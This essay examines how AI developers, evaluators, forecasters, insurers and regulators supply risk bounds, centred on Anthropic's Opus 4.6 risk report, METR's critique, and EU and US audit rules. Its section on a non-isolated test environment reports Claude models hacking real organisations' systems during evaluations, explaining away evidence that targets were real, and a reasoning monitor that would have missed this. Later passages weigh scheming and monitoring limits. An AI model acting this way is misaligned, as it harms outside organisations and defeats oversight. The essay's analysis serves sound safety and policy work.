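In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research in AI or another sensitive field. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates this risk "very low". Its inability argument is that the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was far from automating research.

Anthropic's usual tests could no longer establish this. The model scored near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out parity with an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6. That cut-off was also a supplied bound, based on the test designer's judgement. Anthropic also looked for signs that its models were improving faster than before, and thought, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady.

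The claim therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the probability was above 50%, the threshold it had set.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw the survey questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 49% or one in a million. Even if all 16 employees were perfectly calibrated, their answers could not support an upper limit below 50%. A larger survey with the same options would have the same problem, so METR suggests adding an answer such as "<1%" or letting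 people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 had first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objects in the original version of its review that Anthropic counted this as a "no". METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But if a company rechecks only the worrying answers, any change will make the result more reassuring.

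The survey's wording may have influenced the answers in the same direction. Its title named the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Two other gaps would have remained even with better answers. First, progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, but did not explicitly argue that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first.

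### What outsiders can see

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. In a separate review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Public use is reasonable evidence about a model already released, but nobody has that evidence when a company is deciding whether to release a new model.

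Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the R&D review, but it made no redactions, and METR published a clearly unfavourable verdict on the evidence. Still, if companies can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the blocked ones, and readers can't tell by how much. METR wants companies to have only the right to redact sensitive material. It obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might slip out of control. The companies let METR test internal models and could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

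The best argument for letting developers supply the bound is that even a good outside review depends on what developers reveal. METR knew about the survey's title and the missing answer only because Anthropic shared them. After an earlier review in 2025, METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game them.

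But a developer with full access can miss important facts about its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filter coverage that lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then had an AI model screen the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap may have done no harm, but if anyone had asked Anthropic during those months how much of its traffic the filters covered, it would probably have given a wrong answer in good faith.

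The blogger thezvi (2026) gives another example in *Anthropic Risk Report*. During some tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic's later assessments use different evidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on the observation that capabilities were rising along the expected trend, and added that METR's tests were consistent with this. By August 2026, the company was asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress relative to the period before AI assistance. This test can in principle detect the partial automation that METR was worried about. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a commentary on the August report, reports that the company's measure of capability was growing faster than linearly, although Anthropic judged that the doubling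 had not happened.

The August report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, according to rud.is, because the best task-based tests had reached their limits. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

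### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR distrusts staff surveys partly because of a trial it ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reports that participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which implies that they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down.

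METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. We therefore don't know how much programmers still overestimate the benefit.

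The 2025 trial is a reason to expect large errors in surveys like the one of Anthropic's staff, but not in a particular direction. If the staff shared the bias of the programmers in the trial, they would have overrated the model. That error is conservative for an inability argument, so it would make their "no" more convincing. But judging how much a tool helps with today's work is different from judging whether better tools could turn a model into a colleague, and few employees can have seen the best that a new model can do.

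In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers before the people who do the work.

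### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasters and domain experts have a longer public record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional results in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores their answers to the first 38 questions with known outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts 24.6%.

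Later studies show forecasting errors in both directions. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the predictions of 421 people with AI progress in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts of when AI would match leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with a trial of beginners in a real laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records predictions about the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert.

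| What people predicted | Typical prediction | Outcome | Prediction was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did | Too low |
| Best score on Cybench at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified at the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too slow |
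| Beginners who complete three laboratory tasks with AI help | 27% | 5% | Too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion | Too low |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low |

Most of the errors about capability were underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind for an inability argument. If a developer had used the median forecast for Cybench as an upper limit, that limit would have been 20 points too low within a year. Some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test, so they were partly predicting what companies would disclose.

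The biosecurity studies show how a factual error can distort an estimate of harm. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the virology test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Experts who gave the lower figure because they thought the ability was years away should, by their own reasoning, have given a figure up to five times higher.

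The laboratory trial then suggested that the higher figure might be too pessimistic. In the trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete three tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When 65 of the forecasters learned this, 26 lowered their estimates of the epidemic risk and nine raised them. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so its results become less reassuring as models improve.

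Knowledge of the subject did not guarantee better forecasts. For the group with AI, the median virologist predicted a success rate of 40% and the median superforecaster 16%. The difference could be partly luck, since there were only 17 virologists, and in the 2022 tournament the experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Anyone who offers an estimate should at least have to beat that formula. But the formula is poorly suited to automated research, where the main worry is that progress will suddenly depart from the trend.

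### Insurers and regulators

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Suppose one charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million if a model causes a certain kind of accident. Ignoring expenses and investment income, the insurer loses money on average if the annual chance of an accident is above 1%. Its willingness to sell at that price is therefore evidence that it thinks the chance is lower, and this evidence is harder to dismiss than the opinion of someone who would lose no money by being wrong.

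The price is a much weaker guide to the risk of catastrophes. If the accident could do $10 billion of damage, the insurer would still pay only $100 million, so it would have no reason to charge more than it would for a $100 million accident. It can also exclude the harms it finds hardest to estimate. Insurers estimate risk best from many similar past claims, which don't exist for a new kind of AI risk. One fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. Developers will tend to buy the cheapest policy, which may come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk.

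Regulators can have legal powers to demand evidence, and they can compare several companies, but they need staff who can interpret what they receive. They have reason to be cautious, since people blame them for disasters they allowed, but companies and politicians may press them not to delay a valuable product. A regulator that already sets the tolerance has a further reason to leave the bound to someone else, because if it controlled both numbers, it could approve a difficult case by relaxing either one.

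| Supplier | Access to the facts | Record of accuracy | Interest in the answer | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The best, with blind spots | Rarely scored in public | Their employer wants to release the model | Damage to the company, perhaps years later |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company allows | Short | They need companies' cooperation | Reputation |
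| Domain experts | Good on the harm, limited on the model | Mixed | Varies, and may include funding for their field | Usually small |
| Forecasters | Mostly public information | The longest, often too low on AI capability | Usually small | A worse score |
| Insurers | What the customer discloses | Best where past claims are plentiful | Profit from premiums | Money, up to the policy limit |
| Regulators | Potentially good, through legal powers | Rarely scored | Blame for disasters, pressure to avoid delay | Reputation and political trouble |

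A sensible arrangement would have the developer provide the models and records, outside evaluators test them, and forecasters estimate how much capabilities will grow before the next test. This would reduce the developer's influence over the bound while still using its knowledge, but it wouldn't settle whose estimate to use when the parties disagree.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Developers can always object that outsiders lack the facts, and outsiders can always object that developers have an interest in the answer. Both sides could test these arguments by recording predictions in advance and scoring them once the outcome is known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent forecasting contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with more weight given to forecasters who do well.

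The scoring rule has to reward honesty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.090. Claiming 1% to sound reassuring raises the expected score to 0.098, which is only 9% worse. With the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the same false claim makes the expected score 44% worse. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the main concern is that people will understate small risks.

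Anthropic could have asked each employee in its survey for the probability that someone would turn the model into a replacement researcher within three months, and an outside team could then have checked whether anyone had. Forecasts already exist on the broader question of how much AI might accelerate AI research. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put that question to eight experts and ten superforecasters, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* put similar questions to a larger panel. Developers' staff could answer the same questions, which would show whether their access makes them more accurate.

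Past errors can also provide a margin. Epoch AI's survey included four benchmarks with percentage scores, and the largest underestimate was 20 points, on Cybench. If the error on the next benchmark is exchangeable with those four, it has at most a one in five chance of being the largest of the five. Adding 20 points to the median forecast would then give an upper bound on the next score that holds with at least 80% probability. Reaching 95% would take 19 past benchmarks. The calculation is optimistic if a single breakthrough can raise all the scores at once.

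The people making predictions should not control the outcome. In the same survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high". OpenAI, which decides the rating itself, did raise it. Thezvi expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. An outside judge would therefore need to apply a rule that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

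Scoring works best for quantities that people can observe soon and often, such as the next model's test scores or the gain from better elicitation. It works badly for rare disasters. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent predictions, with none of the predicted events occurring, to confirm that events someone rates at 1% are that rare. Rarer events need proportionally more. A good record on easier questions may not help much either, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

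## Is it enough to err on the safe side?

If nobody can supply an accurate bound, the obvious remedy is to supply a pessimistic one. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes can design it for 30. The engineer then only needs to know that the load is very unlikely to exceed 30 tonnes, and overbuilding the bridge costs much less than a collapse.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI. It recommends "highly conservative" thresholds for dangerous abilities because estimates of risk are uncertain, tests may miss a model's best performance, and users can get around most safeguards. Developers can't recall a model that anyone can download, so for such models the paper suggests a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

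One option for handling uncertainty is to compare the threshold with the top of the confidence interval instead of the average. Suppose a study finds that AI raises amateurs' success at a dangerous task by 10 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 18. If the threshold is 15, the average is below it but the top of the interval is above it, so a cautious developer would run a larger study before claiming to be below the threshold.

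Erring on the safe side is hard to argue with when the estimate is a single number with an obvious safe direction. But most safety arguments combine several numbers, and some of their premises aren't numbers.

### Five cautious estimates multiplied together

Risk models often multiply uncertain factors, as the ransomware model did. Suppose a model has five factors, and for each one experts are 90% sure that the true value is at most three times their median estimate. Suppose also that each factor is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A cautious assessor who multiplies the five upper bounds gets 3⁵ = 243 times the product of the medians.

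If the errors are independent, this is far more caution than a 90% claim requires, because a factor that turns out high will often be offset by one that turns out low. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the true 90% point is 3 to the power √5, or about 12 times the median. If the errors are fully correlated, all the factors are high together and the 90% point is 243 times the median.

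| Correlation between the errors | True 90% point, as a multiple of the median | Chance that the product exceeds 243 times the median | Chance that all five bounds hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.2% | 59% |
| 0.5 between each pair | 70 | 5% | 71% |
| Full | 243 | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the median estimate of the harm is $1 million a year and a regulator tolerates up to $100 million. If the errors are independent, the 90% limit is $12 million and the model passes. If they are fully correlated, the limit is $243 million and the model fails. The five bounds are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the correlation, which someone also has to supply. A simulation that draws each factor separately assumes independence, even though one mistake, such as poor elicitation, could make several factors too low at once.

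Some forms of dependence are worse than full correlation. With two such factors, the product of the bounds is nine times the median. If very high values of one factor tend to coincide with moderately high values of the other, the true product can exceed this limit up to 20% of the time.

The 59% matters when a proof requires each bound to hold separately, because the proof guarantees nothing if even one fails. As in the seven-day argument, doubts about separate premises add up, so 90% confidence in each bound doesn't give 90% confidence in the guarantee. To be 90% sure of all five bounds, however they are correlated, a developer needs 98% confidence in each. In this example, that means raising each bound from 3 to 5.8 times the median.

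As with conservative Bayesian inference, a number that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. If the regulator limits average harm, the result depends mostly on rare cases in which all five factors are enormous. With full correlation, the average is about 9,800 times the median, so even 243 would be much too low.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Padding the inputs doesn't help if the calculation leaves something out. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Even doubling the middle of that range would have given only 12 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

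Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this example to argue that conservative estimates are not enough. A risk assessment gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a developer proves that the risk of harm is one in a million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 100 chance of harm if it is, the possible flaw adds 10 in a million, bringing the total to about 11 in a million. A developer who multiplied the proved figure by ten would still understate the risk. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would reduce the total only from about 11 in a million to about 10 in a million.

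The formula matters most when the proved risk is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* applies it to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. If there is any realistic chance of a flaw in the argument, that figure is no more reassuring than 10⁻²⁰.

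### Choosing the two extra numbers

The formula is a basic rule of probability, so the dispute is about its inputs. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 0.006%, but a statistical model suggested it would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

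None of these rates is a good match for a safety proof. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, while a rounding error usually leaves the conclusion intact. But the choice of rate greatly affects the result. If a flaw carries a one in 100 chance of harm, a flaw rate of 0.006% adds 0.6 in a million to the risk, and a rate of 11% adds 1,100 in a million.

The chance of harm given a flaw is even harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. Estimating it means judging how dangerous the system would be if the safety argument were worthless, which is close to the question the argument was supposed to answer. The chance also depends on what the flaw is. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument, which was that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe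 a destroyed Earth. When they corrected for this, the calculated limit on the risk was lower than before.

Some critics would reject such numbers as having no objective basis. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned of danger to the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that anyone who must choose, even if only to do nothing, has to rely on rough and contested judgements. This is a good reason to take a warning seriously, but it doesn't justify a guarantee, because rough numbers can't establish that the true figure is 11 in a million, even when they show that a claim of one in a million isn't credible.

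Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A developer can't use this reply if people can already describe how its AI system could cause harm.

A second argument reduces the risk more than a bigger margin does. If an independent argument supports the same limit and also has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both are flawed only once in a million cases. The extra risk then falls from 10 in a million to 0.01 in a million. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider also combined several arguments. A disaster would require black holes that don't decay, that can shed their electric charge, and that could consume the Earth quickly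 without already having destroyed stars astronomers can still see. The physicists argued against each of these possibilities. Ord and colleagues found the combination much stronger than any one argument, though not conclusive.

### A test environment that was not isolated

Some premises leave no room for a safety margin because they are either true or false, such as the premise that a computer has no internet connection. Anthropic relied on this premise when it tested its Claude models' hacking ability, and the models broke into real organisations' systems during those tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it ran them without the safeguards its released models have, to measure their full ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this "is safe only if the evaluation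 is appropriately contained".

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests left the test environments connected to the internet without either company knowing. Assuming that the models were much more capable than their scores suggested would not have revealed the connection. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped expose it.

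An assessor could treat a faulty connection as one of the flaws in the formula and give it a probability of, say, 1%, but only after thinking of that possibility. A team that had thought of it could have checked the connection instead.

The investigation also began with a false premise. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that other runs had also had access, and these contained a fourth incident, according to its later assessment. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

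In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, having found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. So the tests had also depended on the models stopping once they had good reason to think a target was real, and nobody had established that they would.

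Isolation alone would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

A second safeguard can fail for the same reason as the first. Anthropic found that the protections on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. An assessor who multiplied the failure rates of the isolation and the monitor, as if they were independent, would have underestimated the risk.

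### Pressure to relax a strict limit

An overly cautious estimate can make a safety filter block every action, or stop a tuning algorithm before its first trial. The software then stays stuck until someone changes the estimate. In a company, the people held up by a strict limit may be able to change it themselves.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This caution worked for one capability level. When the company could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons, it introduced stricter safeguards, even though it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of doing so as reasonable.

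Higher levels might have required much more, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that calls this "currently not possible". Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that it could not meet those requirements alone, and that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act.

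Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so could have triggered very costly measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, reports feeling this pressure but doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. Even so, a strict rule can make the estimates it depends on less trustworthy. Williams and Freund worry that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise they already doubted the company would keep.

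Before this revision, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had argued that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which are arguments strong enough to rule out all but a very small risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt's example is a 0.25% limit on the existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) that a company creates over its lifetime. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, Greenblatt puts the chance that they can make such a case below 20%.

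The difficulty is partly in protecting the model from theft and partly in ruling out scheming. Even if the evidence were very favourable, Greenblatt might still see a 3% chance that the model was scheming. Getting from 3% to 0.25% takes a further twelvefold reduction. Restricting and monitoring the model might reduce the risk tenfold, but Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve this at a cost it could bear. Greenblatt also expects companies to continue without a high-assurance case, because a long pause would let competitors overtake them. Greenblatt thinks a relatively careful company often should continue, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from others.

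More optimistic researchers reply that companies can already make a good case about narrower dangers, such as misuse by people with modest resources. For far more capable systems, they suggest a chain of trusted AIs, each helping to check a slightly more capable successor. Some think this could bring confidence above 90% or even 95%. But 95% confidence leaves a 5% risk, which is 20 times Greenblatt's limit. In a chain of ten systems, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable to reach 95% overall.

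A stronger reply is that companies would have a reason to spend more on safety research if they had to demonstrate low risk before proceeding. This argument supports a law better than a voluntary promise, because a law would also bind competitors. Williams and Freund similarly say that if Anthropic's problem is that no company can act alone, it should push harder for regulation.

People also disagree about whether companies should attempt a safety case that will probably fail. Writing one can expose gaps, such as tests that would miss rare dangerous behaviour. Greenblatt worries that it encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe, and prefers work that could produce clear evidence of danger.

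Greenblatt's argument is convincing for limits that companies can't meet. However, Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse show that a strict rule can work when compliance is difficult but possible. When compliance is impossible, raising the tolerance openly is better than lowering the estimates until they meet the limit, because outsiders can then see that the company has decided to accept more risk.

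### Evidence that padding works

Developers could check their margins against outcomes. Over many assessments, about 90% of their 90% upper bounds should hold. If only 70% hold, the margins are too small, and if nearly all hold, the margins are larger than claimed. The pattern of failures would also help developers decide how to combine bounds. If all five bounds hold in about 59% of assessments, the errors are probably close to independent, but if all five hold in nearly 90%, the errors mostly occur together.

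Safety margins can't reveal flawed arguments, so independent teams would have to rework past safety arguments and count the errors that change a conclusion. By the rule of three, showing that such errors affect fewer than one argument in 1,000 would take about 3,000 arguments with no such error, far more than anyone has written for advanced AI. A company could test its isolation checks more easily by planting harmless faults in its test environments. If staff found all 30 planted faults, the company could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of similar ones, but this result wouldn't apply to kinds of faults nobody had thought to plant.

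It would also help to know what companies do when a margin would block a release. If a company delays the release or gathers more evidence, rather than recalculating the bound whenever it is inconvenient, that shows the margin constrains it to some extent.

A record without incidents supports a margin only if someone has looked thoroughly for incidents. In March 2026, METR drew some reassurance from Claude Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account in March. METR may still have been right that the risk was very low, since the break-in happened in testing and was far from a catastrophe.

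## What should an audit do with a supplied bound?

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) probably contains the most detailed public rules on safety margins for advanced AI. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, though signing is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the drafters expected to come from 5 to 15 companies.

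### Who sets the margin in Europe

Under Commitment 3, a company estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The estimate can be a word like "moderate", or a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. An auditor can check how the company arrived at "unlikely", but can't calculate how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the conclusion.

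Under Commitment 4, the company defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of its abilities, and safeguards that users get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and reassess it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

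The company therefore chooses both the tolerance and most of the supplied bounds, and the main check is that it must explain its choices. By the time a model reaches the market, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, normally receives a report in which the company justifies its decision and details the margins. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to breaking values, though the company can describe them in words.

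The chapter's appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, also require qualified outside evaluators to test the model. A company can skip this only if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it again chooses how much uncertainty to add.

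In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing without having to disclose these judgement calls as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating how companies make them. The reports to the AI Office should already contain some of this information, but companies need to publish only summaries, and only when necessary. A shared taxonomy would also let the AI Office compare companies' margins, which is hard when each company uses its own terms.

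### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

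The office is small for this task. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with the most capable models received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by AI agents, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that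 far, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). These are early steps, and it is much easier to show that a company failed to document a margin than to show that a documented margin is too small.

### Company policies and American law

The companies' own policies leave them similar freedom. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds on automated tests that prompt a closer look at a model. An internal group then advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't specify how improbable such harm has to be, so its tolerance for risk is incomplete. Google DeepMind builds its margin into alert thresholds that it can change.

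Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had kept to the sixfold figure, but the figure was still a supplied bound, because nobody had shown that a dangerous ability couldn't emerge within a sixfold increase. Since the policy's 2026 revision, the company has relied instead on written risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. It can explain a margin much better in a report than with a single multiple, but it is harder to tell when the company has broken its own rule.

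Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring audits. Large developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York don't require (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But they are audits of compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company applied its 10-point margin to every test, even if the company had no good reason to choose 10.

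The law doesn't seem to supply the missing tolerance either. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but the word "material" doesn't specify how likely it must be.

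### Seven steps for an auditor

The Code doesn't explain how to examine a margin once a company has reported it. The procedure below combines existing rules and statistical practice with some inferences from the ways supplied bounds have gone wrong.

| What the auditor does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|
| Lists every supplied bound, including unwritten ones | The Code requires companies to explain their assumptions about how people will use a model. Extending this to every premise is an inference |
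| Separates tolerances from factual claims | An inference, since only factual claims can be false |
| Records who supplied each bound and on what grounds | The Code requires a justification. Recording the supplier's interests is an inference |
| Calculates each bound's breaking value | Sensitivity analysis in statistics |
| Obtains a second estimate from people who haven't seen the first | An inference from the way experts influence one another |
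| Tests the bound where data allow | Remeasurement under new conditions, as Patel and Jung did for car detectors |
| Sets an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the question | The Code's rules on updating reports |

The first step, listing the assumptions, is the easiest to do badly because a developer's list will contain only the assumptions the developer noticed. For example, neither Anthropic nor its contractor noticed that their test environments were connected to the internet. An auditor can find more assumptions by going through the argument line by line and listing each statement that was not established by a proof or a measurement.

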